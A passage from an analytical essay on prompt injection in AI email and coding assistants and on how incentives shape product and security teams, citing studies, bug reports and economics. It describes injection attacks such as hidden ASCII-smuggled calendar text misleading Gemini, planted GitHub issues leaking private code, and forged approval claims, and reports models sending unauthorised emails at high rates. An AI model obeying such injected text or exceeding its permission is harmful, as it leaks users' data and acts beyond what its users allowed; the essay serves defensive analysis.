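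Google takes a similar view. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem a company solves before moving on. In its headline, Nolan's (2025) Fortune article *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* quotes experts who call the risks "a feature not a bug". That is true of the model's tendency to act on what it reads, but not necessarily of every action it then takes, and a company can still control many of those actions.

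### What the assistant loses with each protection

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick way to see when an injection can lead to stolen data. An agent is at risk if it combines access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The features that sell the email assistant give it all three. Removing any one would break the combination, and the table shows what users would lose in each case.

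| Capability | How the company could remove it | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Give the assistant only public files and the current email | Answers that need contracts, past correspondence or customer records |
| Untrusted content | Let it read only text written inside the company | Help with customers and suppliers, who write much of the mail |
| A way out | Let it write drafts but never contact the outside world | Replies that go out while the user is busy or asleep |

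The middle option is harder than it looks because a message from inside the company can still contain an outsider's text, for example when a colleague forwards a customer's email or attaches a supplier's document.

Willison lists attacks of this kind on products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack, ChatGPT and GitLab's Duo chatbot, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Removing the "send" button isn't enough, because data can also leave through a web request, an image loaded from an outside server or a link that the user clicks. An assistant that only writes drafts may therefore still be able to leak data through a route that its product team never thought of as a way to send anything.

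Asking the user to approve each message keeps most of the feature but takes time. If a user receives 40 drafts a day and spends 20 seconds checking each, approval takes about 13 minutes. Users in a hurry may start approving drafts unread, in which case the approval step still delays messages but gives much less protection.

A more selective rule may preserve more of the product's functionality. David C recommends lowering a model's privileges to the level of the person whose text it is processing, an idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The assistant could search confidential files for a colleague but use only the public price list while it handles a customer's email. The product team would lose only automated replies to outsiders that need confidential files, and a person could write these.

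Breaking the trifecta doesn't rule out other kinds of harm. The attack behind the resignation letter in OpenAI's test, for example, needed no private data. An injected instruction might also make the assistant delete files or agree to a contract. The company has to consider each tool's possible harm separately.

### When a true message and a forged one look alike

Some hostile emails don't contain anything that looks like an attack. Suppose a message asks the assistant to arrange a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should help if that claim is true, but may pay a fraudster if it is false. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) gives this example and argues that the usual aim of separating instructions from data misses such attacks, because the hard part is deciding whether a claim is true and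 what it permits.

The paper borrows from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same questions to an agent's actions. An attacker can supply a false answer, such as a forged approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

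The impossibility argument compares a real approval with one that an attacker has forged to look identical in everything the assistant can check. Because the assistant has the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, *q*, in both. It therefore refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *q* and pays the fraudster with probability *q*. These two error rates always add up to 1, so the company can lower one only by raising the other.

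Suppose 100 such emails arrive and five are forged. Paying everyone would pay five fraudsters, while refusing everyone would turn away 95 honest employees. If a fraud costs £500 and a wrong refusal costs £10 in staff time, paying everyone costs £2,500 and refusing everyone costs £950. If a wrong refusal costs £50 instead, refusing everyone costs £4,750, so paying everyone is cheaper. A product team and a security team that disagree about the cost of a wrong refusal could therefore recommend opposite settings for the same assistant.

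The argument depends on the two situations being impossible to tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show such a pair will always exist. The assistant could look up the approval in the expenses system, ask the user, or accept only messages with a digital signature, but each check covers only some claims, and an attacker can choose a claim that it doesn't cover. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents do more without supervision, though a company could avoid much of the problem by keeping its assistant's job narrow.

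To test current protections against such messages, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed some existing authority, for instance that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other version made no such claim. They then tested whether two of Meta's injection detectors could tell the versions apart. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The emails contained none of the stock phrases that such detectors learn to recognise, so the test shows a gap in these two products, but a better detector may be possible.

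The paper also tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have sent an email. The original model sent one in 49.8% of the neutral cases and 54.0% of the cases with a false claim of authority. SecAlign sent one in 85.1% and 88.2%, respectively. Both models often exceeded their permission even without a false claim of authority, and the protective training was associated with more unauthorised emails.

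SecAlign also lost some usefulness in a separate test with about 4,300 human-written injections. Neither model sent any emails, but the original model warned the user of 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign warned of only 54.6%. A product team that counted only sent emails would have seen no difference between them. These results cover one family of models, and other training methods may work better.

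Another experiment had no attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one task the assistant was allowed to do and one it wasn't, such as confirming a commitment to an outside supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user had also said outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two fell to zero.

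One added sentence therefore prevented most of these mistakes, and would also make them easier to label. An unapproved message is plainly a flaw if the user has said that outside messages need approval. Otherwise, the product team can argue that the assistant made a reasonable guess. A written limit won't stop every attacker, however. In a different test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the user hadn't authorised any sending, but an attacking model that could revise its emails still got an email sent in 96.7% of cases.

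An assistant may be especially likely to exceed its permission when it has no history with a user. In the paper's tests, three models with no earlier exchanges to learn from carried out requests outside the job a user had given them about 30% to 36% of the time. After the models had seen a history of permitted requests, the rates ranged from 7% to 24.5%. A company that tests the assistant on long conversations could therefore underestimate how often it will exceed its permission in a user's first week.

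### What protection outside the model costs

If training can't guarantee that the model will ignore an attack, the company can restrict it with rules that don't depend on its judgement. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a well-known design of this kind. One model receives only the user's request and plans the steps. Another reads the untrusted text but can't choose what happens next. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks this before any tool runs.

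Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the part number in Ana's email and send her the price. The system completes its plan before it reads the email, so Ana's message can supply the part number but can't add a step that sends a different file. The method is less suitable when the user says, "Do whatever Ana needs," because the plan then has to come from the email.

Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office-style work while reading planted instructions. The unprotected agent completed 84%, so a user of CaMeL loses at least one in 12 of the tasks that the unprotected agent would have finished. CaMeL allowed no successful injections of the kind it was designed to stop, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and customers usually pay by the token.

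Whether that is acceptable depends on which tasks the assistant can no longer do. Losing a few rare tasks that users can easily do themselves may not matter much. If the lost tasks are mostly requests to act on what a customer has written, the assistant has lost much of its purpose, even though the overall score fell by only seven points.

Later systems have tried to reduce this loss of usefulness. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs, but they gave a figure for lost usefulness only for CaMeL and for a system called RTBAS, which lost about 2%. For several of the others, they gave no figure for any drawback. A product manager may therefore find no published research on how a protection will affect task completion.

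Another of the seven, Progent, checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. It can sit between an existing agent and its tools, so the product team doesn't have to rebuild the agent, as it would with CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open-weight model and found that it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The rate didn't rise when they wrote an attack specifically against Progent. They describe this as one small test and warn that other defences that looked strong on fixed benchmarks failed once attackers adapted to them.

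Security checks can block more legitimate work when the agent has more power over a computer. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that a system of checks on commands and file changes denied 11.1% of legitimate tasks in the paper's own benchmark.

### Is prompt injection itself a vulnerability?

Joseph Thacker, who earns money by reporting security bugs, thinks that people usually give the label to the wrong part of the system. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, uses an application that lets people chat with their email. His argument has four steps, the last of which he implies without stating:

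1. An application that handles strangers' emails has to show untrusted text to the model, and telling the model to ignore instructions in that text doesn't work every time.
2. The text usually does harm only because the application lets the model's output do something, such as load an outside image, send an email or fetch a web page.
3. Developers can close each of these routes with a different change. They can restrict where images come from, ask the user to approve outgoing mail, or let the model open only addresses that the user supplied.
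4. The vulnerability is the part that developers could change to prevent the harm.

He concludes that the vulnerability is what the application allows the model to do, and that prompt injection is how the attack reaches it. He estimates from his own experience that this is true in about 95% of cases.

Thacker also has a financial stake, because bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, usually pay only for the first report of a problem. He says some programmes treat several reports as duplicates because each mentions prompt injection, even though the bugs need different fixes. For example, if one researcher reports that the assistant loads outside images and another reports that it sends unapproved emails, fixing the first problem won't fix the second.

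Thacker's argument is weakest where the model's answer can do harm by itself. He gives the example of a system that reads security logs and decides which events should trigger an alert. An attacker who gets text into the logs could make it ignore a real break-in. The attack doesn't need the system to send an email or make a web request, so the company can't prevent it by removing a permission. A person could check every log entry, but then the company wouldn't need the system. Thacker accepts that in such cases prompt injection is a vulnerability in its own right.

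His friend Daniel Miessler, who also works in security, disagrees about the rest. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) compares a language model with the Pope, whose job requires him to go close to large crowds, where he is easier to attack. The Pope's security staff may have to accept this, but it still belongs in their assessment of the danger. Miessler counts a weakness as a vulnerability if someone can attack it and it adds to the system's total risk, whether or not anyone can remove it.

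Miessler adds that everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, although it too comes from confusing instructions with data. David C considers this comparison dangerous, but it is less of a problem here because Miessler uses it to classify the weakness and doesn't suggest that the same fix would work. He also worries that engineers who describe the model's confusion as unavoidable may stop looking for designs that avoid it.

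Thacker and Miessler agree on most of the facts. Thacker accepts that injection may be unavoidable, and Miessler accepts that a bug bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its harm. They disagree about how to use the word "vulnerability": Thacker wants to use it to identify what a developer should change, while Miessler wants to use it to remind the company of everything that could go wrong.

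A company can record both a flaw and an accepted risk for the same system. For the email assistant, the security team could report "sends files outside without approval" as a flaw and assign it to an engineer. It could separately record "may act on hostile text in emails" as an accepted risk and assign that to a director. If the company recorded only the flaw, it could close the report and forget the underlying weakness, and the next tool it added might open another route for the same attack.

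### Google and the hidden calendar text

In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail reported that hidden text could mislead Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The technique, called ASCII smuggling, uses characters that people can't see but a language model can read. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September and received a "no action" response.

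BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google justified its decision by saying the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". The quotes come from an account of Google's reply by FireTail, the other side in the dispute.

Some of the coverage made the attack sound like theft. According to the headline of Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), the flaw could send a user's sensitive information to a stranger. The researcher, who publishes as vict0ni, demonstrates something narrower in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*. Hidden text in a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting" made Gemini describe it to the user as an optional meeting. Other hidden text changed the organiser and the link that Gemini reported.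 The user didn't have to accept the invitation first. These demonstrations show Gemini giving false information rather than sending out private data, though a false link could lead to theft later.

Google's reason has some merit, since anyone can lie in the visible text of an invitation, and removing hidden characters wouldn't stop them. But people usually protect themselves from social engineering by reading messages carefully. Here a careful user sees a normal invitation, because the false details appear only in Gemini's answer. The attack also fits Thacker's exception, since the harmful result is the answer itself.

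The weakness also seems to have been easy to fix. In FireTail's tests, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, apparently by removing the hidden characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Most users would never notice the removal, because they can't see the characters. FireTail has a commercial interest in these attacks because it developed a way for organisations to detect them, but that doesn't explain why competing assistants did better in the same tests.

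More than one kind of hidden character caused the problem. FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in emoji worked on Gemini and, on a second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant.

Google has treated other reports about Gemini differently. In May 2024, researchers at the security firm WithSecure reported an attack in which the assistant deceived its user. According to WithSecure's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, Google acknowledged an "Abuse Risk" but said it wouldn't fix the problem for now. WithSecure noted that Google already blocked the most serious attempts to extract data and that this kind of deception was hard to prevent. Google's answer was close to accepting the risk, though WithSecure's account doesn't show whether a named person at Google took responsibility for it.

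In 2025, Noma Security reported that text planted in a company's documents or other data could make Gemini Enterprise expose confidential information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* says Google worked with the researchers, changed how the product retrieved information, and fully separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product. These substantial changes show that Google treated the problem as a flaw.

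In these three cases, Google fixed the weakness when data could leak without the user's help and declined to fix it when the attacker still had to deceive the user. Three cases are too few to show that this is Google's policy, but the distinction matches its stated reason for rejecting FireTail's report.

Google's bug bounty rules make the distinction less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the programme, announced in October 2025, covers "phishing enablement" as well as stolen data and unauthorised actions. Phishing means tricking people with fake messages or websites, and a false meeting link could help an attacker do that. Whether the FireTail attack would qualify depends on how Google defines "phishing enablement".

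Google also accepts some responsibility for protecting users from hostile text. It says on a help page that Gemini checks files for suspicious links or prompts and tells users when it has blocked a security risk. A user who reads that page could reasonably expect Gemini to look for instructions that people can't see.

### When users connect the tools themselves

Google controls how Gemini reads a calendar. Responsibility is harder to assign when users choose the tools, as they often do with coding agents, which read and edit code for programmers. Many of these agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Willison warned in 2025 that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and that they can easily assemble the lethal trifecta without noticing.

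One of his examples needed only one connector, made by GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public issues (problem reports that outsiders can file), read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to a project). An attacker could therefore write an issue that led the agent to put private information in a pull request where others could see it.

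GitHub could say that the user had authorised every action, the model's developer could say that the model had followed the text it received, and the people responsible for MCP could say that the protocol had passed the messages on correctly. All three claims could be true while the user's private code still leaked.

Willison concludes that vendors can't protect people who combine these capabilities themselves, so users have to avoid the combination. That is useful advice for a careful programmer, but, much like the label "expected behaviour", it makes the user responsible for avoiding the risk. It also assumes that users can recognise every way a tool might send information out, and Willison says these are almost limitless.

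The vendor still chooses many of the conditions under which the agent works. In 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for customers on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, the tool stops to ask for approval less often. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, takes the decision as a sign of Anthropic's confidence in the mode. Programmers can get more done, but they also have fewer chances to stop an injected instruction. If an attack succeeds under the default settings, Anthropic would bear more responsibility than if the programmer had turned the approvals off.

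### What a vendor gains from a label

Calling a weakness a flaw usually creates the most immediate work and expense for a vendor. Engineers have to fix it, which may delay other work, and the vendor may owe a researcher a payment. The benefit is that the vendor can announce a fix. With prompt injection, that announcement can mislead people if the vendor has blocked only one route of attack and the model is still as easy to confuse as before.

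Classifying a weakness as an accepted risk lets the vendor keep the feature and the launch date. It also creates a record that someone knew about the weakness, which could embarrass the vendor after an attack. But the next team to add a tool can read that record and ask whether the decision still makes sense.

"Expected behaviour" is the least burdensome label for the vendor. It requires no repair and no named owner, and a bug bounty may not pay for the report. But the vendor can lose control of how the issue is reported. After Google declined to act, FireTail published its findings, and the headlines described a security flaw that Google refused to fix. None of this shows that Google chose its answer to save money. The people who made the decision may have acted for the stated reason, that users could still be deceived in other ways.

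A behaviour is accurately labelled "expected" when removing it would take away something users want, and when the people at risk can see it and refuse it. Changing a delivery address at a customer's request is expected behaviour, provided the user knows the assistant can do this and can turn it off. Sending a stranger the confidential price list fails the first condition, because no user wanted the assistant to be able to do that. Gemini's reading of hidden calendar text fails both, because users gain nothing from it and can't see that the text is there.

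Documentation can satisfy the second condition, but only if it is specific. A user who reads that AI makes mistakes won't learn that a stranger's email might cause the assistant to send a file. OpenAI's advice to keep Atlas logged out of accounts it doesn't need is better because users can act on it. The email assistant's users would also need to know which messages it reads, which files it can open and what it can send without asking. Even then, the customers whose details are in those files haven't read the help page and can't turn the assistant off.

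## What each team is rewarded for

Even if the product and security teams agreed on which weaknesses in the email assistant were flaws, someone would have to find time to fix them. The engineers could spend next week adding a calendar feature or limiting which files the assistant opens for outsiders, but not both. Their choice may depend on which kind of work the company notices and rewards.

### One task that counts and one that doesn't

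*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of workers who have several duties, some easier to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests don't measure. Rewarding one duty can therefore change how much attention the others get, as well as how hard people work overall.

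Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel Prize lecture, describes a version with only two tasks. For a software team, these could be features and protection. Let *e*₁ be the hours spent on features and *e*₂ the hours spent on protection, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the reward for an hour of each. If an hour of either is equally tiring, the team's benefit from its work is

*a*₁*e*₁ + *a*₂*e*₂ − *C*(*e*₁ + *e*₂)

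where *C* is the personal cost of the total effort. Moving one hour from protection to features leaves *C* unchanged and raises the reward by *a*₁ − *a*₂. If *a*₁ is larger, the team gains from every hour it moves, so it ends up doing no protection at all. It will willingly do some of each only if the two rewards are equal.

If the company can't measure protection, it can't pay for it, so *a*₂ is zero, and the company can make the rewards equal only by cutting *a*₁ to zero too. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in their model, an employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for the measured part of a job if the job is worthless when the worker neglects the unmeasured part. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix.

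A company with a poor measure of protection could still use it, but only for a small part of people's pay. For a single task, Holmström works out the best share of each extra dollar of measured output to give the worker:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + *r* × *v* × *k*)

*r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, *v* is how much luck affects the measure, and *k* is how quickly extra effort becomes harder. With a perfect measure, *v* is zero and the worker gets the full dollar. If the product of the three is 1, the worker gets 50 cents, and if it is 99, one cent. Luck strongly affects whether anyone attacks a company in a given year, so a bonus for avoiding attacks should be small.

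Holmström concludes that an employer can encourage hard-to-measure work either by paying for it directly, however poor the measure, or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it.

Holmström notes that most employees are on fixed pay, but a promotion, a director's praise or the wish to avoid an angry meeting about a missed date can influence them in much the same way as a bonus. He thinks pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive, whether explicit or not, was probably one cause of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Successful exploration is easy to see, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry almost no risk.

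### Ten engineer-weeks

Suppose the assistant's product team has ten engineer-weeks to spend. A week on features is worth $60,000 to the firm and adds $1,000 to the team's bonus. A week on protection is worth $100,000 in avoided losses but adds nothing to the bonus.

| How the team spends the ten weeks | Value to the firm | Team's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All on features | $600,000 | $10,000 |
| Five on each | $800,000 | $5,000 |
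| All on protection | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the engineers plan their time around the bonus, they will spend all ten weeks on features and the firm will forgo $400,000. This can happen even if they are careful and know every figure in the table.

In practice, the first week of protection is usually worth more than the tenth. Suppose the first is worth $150,000 and each later one is worth $15,000 less than the one before. The firm would then do best by spending six weeks on protection and four on features, for a total of $915,000. With the bonus, all ten weeks would still go to features, and the firm would forgo $315,000.

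In the simpler figures, six weeks of protection work are worth as much as ten weeks of feature work, so the firm could drop the bonus and ask the team to work on protection. People might work less hard without a bonus, but the firm would still gain if they did more than six weeks' worth of work. The case for dropping the bonus would be weaker if the firm had underestimated the value of features, for instance by ignoring the benefits of early release.

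Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer dividing work between two people should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other, then give strong incentives only to the person whose work it can measure. Separate product and security teams seem to apply this idea, but their work is hard to separate completely. A security engineer can discover that the assistant opens confidential files for strangers, but a product engineer usually has to rewrite that part of the assistant, so the repair still competes with features for the same ten weeks.

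### Paying for closed tickets

The company might try to correct the imbalance by rewarding security work too. An obvious measure is the number of security tickets, or reported problems, that an engineer closes. Suppose the company pays $300 per ticket. An engineer who spends a week on one serious repair earns $300, while one who spends the week on minor tickets can close ten and earn $3,000.

| How an engineer spends a week | Tickets closed | Value to the firm | Bonus |
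|---|---|---|---|
| Building features | 0 | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| Making one serious repair | 1 | $100,000 | $300 |
| Closing minor tickets | 10 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

The team now gains most from closing minor tickets. After ten weeks it has closed 100 of them, which looks like excellent progress but is worth only $50,000 to the company. That is $550,000 less than when the company didn't reward protection at all. A smaller payment of $50 a ticket would neither help nor hurt, because the team would go back to building features.

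Holmström describes this as a misaligned measure, one that people can raise without producing what the employer wants. One of his examples is the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer. As the targets got tighter, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. Closing easy tickets is legal, but it raises the measure in a similar way.

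Some AI testers work with measures that are easy to count but too narrow. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems to find harmful behaviour, or do closely related work. One had tested a government chatbot against a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive words, writing prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. Another, at a social media company, said that his team discussed only the keywords it had been assigned. A manager can easily see how much of such a list a team has covered, but the test would miss dangerous advice that uses none of the listed words.

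The company could pay more for serious tickets. At $4,000 each, the serious repair in the table would earn the engineers more than any other use of their week. But the product team could then earn more by having a routine repair classed as serious, so someone with no stake in the bonus would have to rate each flaw.

### Why a quiet year earns little credit

A year without a break-in is very weak evidence of how well a security team has done its work, even though break-ins are the most natural measure of protection.

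Suppose ten weeks of protection work cut the yearly chance of a $25 million data leak from 5% to 1%. This saves the firm an average of $1,000,000 a year, as in the earlier example. A director who hasn't followed the work thinks there is a 50% chance that the team did it properly. The year then passes without a leak. The chance of that was 99% if the team did the work and 95% if it didn't, so the director's confidence should rise only from 50% to 51%. If each year is independent, the director would need 54 years without a leak to reach 90% confidence.

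A leak is much stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely if the team neglected the work as if it did the work. After one leak, the director's confidence that the team did the work should fall from 50% to about 17%. The team may have done everything right and been unlucky, but this is hard to show from the outcome alone.

Holmström shows that the best pay scheme in his basic model uses results as evidence in this way. It rewards results that are more likely when people work hard and punishes results that are more likely when they don't, with larger rewards and punishments for stronger evidence. A company that judged its security team only by whether leaks occurred would therefore give the team a little credit for each year without a leak and a lot of blame when one happened.

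*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports a similar difficulty described by people who work on AI ethics at technology companies. Even when their advice changed a product, they found it hard to evaluate the harm they had averted. One said they couldn't promise, as others might, to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric by the end of Q3".

Attack tests can give the director better evidence of the team's work. For example, 40 of 500 test emails might extract the price list before a repair, and only 2 afterwards. But a bonus based on that result could also reward the wrong thing, because the team would gain most by blocking those particular emails, so someone outside the team would have to keep writing new ones.

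### Why the security team may block too much

The security team's own rewards can also lead it to make decisions that are bad for the company. Suppose a new feature would earn $600,000 but has a 1% chance of causing a $25 million leak. The expected loss is $250,000, which leaves an expected gain of $350,000, so the company should release the feature. It should do so as long as the chance of a leak is below 2.4%.

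The security engineer who reviews the feature has different incentives. If there is a leak, she may lose her job, which would cost her the equivalent of $200,000. If she blocks the feature, she has to sit through an unpleasant meeting, which she would pay $500 to avoid. She gets no credit for the sales if the feature succeeds. Blocking it is better for her whenever the chance of a leak is above 0.25%, so she would block many features that the company should release. These amounts are invented, but she would block too many features whenever she risks a lot from a leak and little from a lost sale.

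Time without a leak is another misaligned measure. A security team can extend it by protecting features well or by keeping them away from customers. Keeping them away takes the security team less time, but the product team loses the sales. Similarly, the security team has little reason to loosen the email filter that wrongly blocked 9,999 messages to stop 99 attacks if it answers only for attacks that get through, while customers complain to the product team about missing replies. A security engineer who can't block a release may protect herself by reporting every possible problem, as Vachon's overworked reviewer did.

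Over-blocking follows from the model, but the interview studies discussed here didn't count how many harmless features security staff had blocked. The nearest thing to an example is in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter, 2025), where a software architect at a financial company said the company's 2,000 pages of security guidelines limited what it could offer customers. The guidelines may have been too strict, or right for a company that looks after people's money.

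### What people in the industry report

Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter of RWTH Aachen University interviewed 19 people at 12 German software companies, in sectors including finance, car making and public transport. They sought developers, architects and project managers who deal with security, so the results mostly reflect the views of people who build software rather than specialist security engineers. They asked open questions, and two of them independently sorted the answers into 13 challenges.

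Conflicts over priorities were mentioned five times and high costs seven times. A manager at a large supply-chain company explained that customers never say they don't need security, but often put features first when they have to choose. This suggests that product teams may put features first because customers do, not just to earn bonuses. An engineer with no bonus might make the same choice.

Mattukat and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to represent the industry or show cause and effect. They found participants through professional contacts and asked them to pass on the invitation, so people interested in security may have been more likely to take part. The number of mentions measures only how often a challenge came up, so a rarely mentioned one could still do the most damage.

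Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people who attacked AI systems for a living or for research, or worked with people who did, so the group was closer to the security side. Eleven described testing that began after engineers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a serious finding could force the company to rebuild part of the product and delay delivery.

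One tester described what happened when his team found a flaw in weather-forecasting software. The team first made it produce false reports of weather disasters, which managers liked enough to consider using to promote the product on social media. Later, the testers got in through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied the AI system. The managers were furious and told them to stop. The tester said the flaw lay in the system's architecture and the defending team couldn't fix it.

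Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Both men were outsourced testers, so their employers may have worried about upsetting a client. So a security engineer may report too little if her boss wants the product to pass, though she may block too much if her boss will blame her for an attack.

These interviews also have limits. More than half the participants had been doing this work for less than a year, and five were university researchers. Many looked for harmful or forbidden content rather than ways to steal data. Managers might also have told the stories differently. The weather company's managers, for example, may have had good reasons to stop an attack on working sensors.

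Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Much of the interviewees' work concerned fairness, toxic content or misinformation, so their experience is comparable to that of security teams but is not direct evidence about them. A security engineer can often demonstrate a flaw with one working attack, while an ethics specialist may have to show a small difference in how a system treats thousands of people.

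The ethics staff reported that product teams had no clear incentive to do work that took extra time and didn't count towards their goals. Those goals usually covered two weeks to three months. Teams were likely to keep postponing any improvement that took longer or wasn't among their formal goals. This resembles the ten-week example, although the researchers heard it mainly from the people whose requests had been postponed.

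### Could skills, time and process explain it?

The two teams might clash even if the company rewarded them the same way. Developers may not know how to build a secure system, may have no time to learn, or may work for a company that never decided when security staff should review a new feature. In those cases, changing their bonuses would do little good.

The German interviews mostly support this explanation. The table lists all 13 challenges, with a judgement about which explanation each fits best. Lack of awareness, for example, could fit either, because people may overlook security through ignorance or because nobody rewards them for thinking about it.

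| Challenge | Mentions | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of security | 12 | Difficulty or skills |
| Continuous change | 8 | Difficulty or skills |
| High costs | 7 | Either |
| Poorly adapted processes | 6 | Process |
| Increased workload | 6 | Either |
| Lack of security awareness | 6 | Either |
| Conflicts over priorities | 5 | Rewards |
| Variety of technologies | 5 | Difficulty or skills |
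| Regulatory requirements | 5 | Difficulty or skills |
| Separated responsibilities | 3 | Process |
| Lack of experts | 3 | Difficulty or skills |
| Complex infrastructure | 2 | Difficulty or skills |
| Lack of expertise | 2 | Difficulty or skills |

Sorted this way, 46 of the 70 mentions fit difficulty, skills or process, only five point mainly to competing rewards, and 19 could fit either explanation. Mattukat and colleagues similarly attribute most of the trouble to complexity, low awareness and unsuitable processes, and say that a shortage of skilled people makes it worse.

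*The Current State of Security* (Langstrof and Sabau, 2024), an earlier study from the same research group, also supports the process explanation. Langstrof and Sabau interviewed people at 20 companies and found that the companies used many of the security techniques recommended in the literature, but often hadn't made them part of a formal, standard process. Such a company might know how to test the email assistant and still not do it before every release.

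But a shortage of skills can result from what a company rewards. One manager in the German study said his company, which had more than 1,000 employees, had no security experts. A company of that size could probably hire one if its leaders thought the work important enough. Mattukat and colleagues add that low awareness among managers and customers makes security hard to finance.

Lack of time is even harder to separate from rewards. *Investigate how developers and managers view security design in software* surveyed seven developers and two managers whose product had recently suffered a malware attack. Both groups blamed a lack of skills, and about seven of the nine people said they had traded security for something else. One developer concentrated on finishing the required features and never found time to check them against the security guidelines. A manager said developers tended to focus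 on how many pieces of work they finished in each short development cycle.

The developer may have had too little time, or may have had enough and spent it on the work that was rewarded. The survey can't show which, partly because it asked people directly whether a short schedule, a lack of skills or a trade-off with user-friendliness had led to the attack, and people can be led to an answer when the question names it. A company could learn more by giving a team two extra weeks without telling it how to use them. The team would probably spend some of that time on protection if it had only been short of time, but would build more features if rewards were the problem.

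A few of the findings are hard to explain by skills, time or process alone. A tester whose boss hints that the defenders should win already has the skill to find problems, but the boss would prefer fewer findings. Better training would make this conflict worse. Testing earlier might reduce it, because problems would be easier to fix, but that would work by changing what the boss stood to lose.

One of the ethics specialists joined a major product launch three months before release and summarized the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." This happened even though the company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. Three months may have been too short to fix everything, but the findings didn't matter because somebody had decided that the launch date was more important.

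Conflict also seems to have depended on what the ethics staff wanted the product team to do. Ahlawat and colleagues found that their participants had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem often interferes with a product team's goals in a way that measuring it doesn't. Measurement was sometimes difficult because the staff had to invent new methods. But product teams could decline to act even on reliable measurements, which suggests that a lack of skill wasn't the main obstacle.

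Some product teams that had been willing to cooperate stopped when economic pressure increased. The pressure changed which work their managers valued most, and it may also have left their engineers with less time.

None of this proves that the product teams made the wrong decisions. A manager with no bonus at stake might have kept the same launch date. The specialist who was told that the findings didn't matter also thought product managers should make the final choice, since they have to consider a product's benefits and costs as well as its dangers.

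A company could test the effect of rewards by changing them for some of its teams while keeping their training, staffing, deadlines and review process the same. It would need to count both the serious flaws left at release and the harmless features that never reached customers, because a team that released nothing would have no flaws to count.

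## Why a company may gain by releasing first and fixing later

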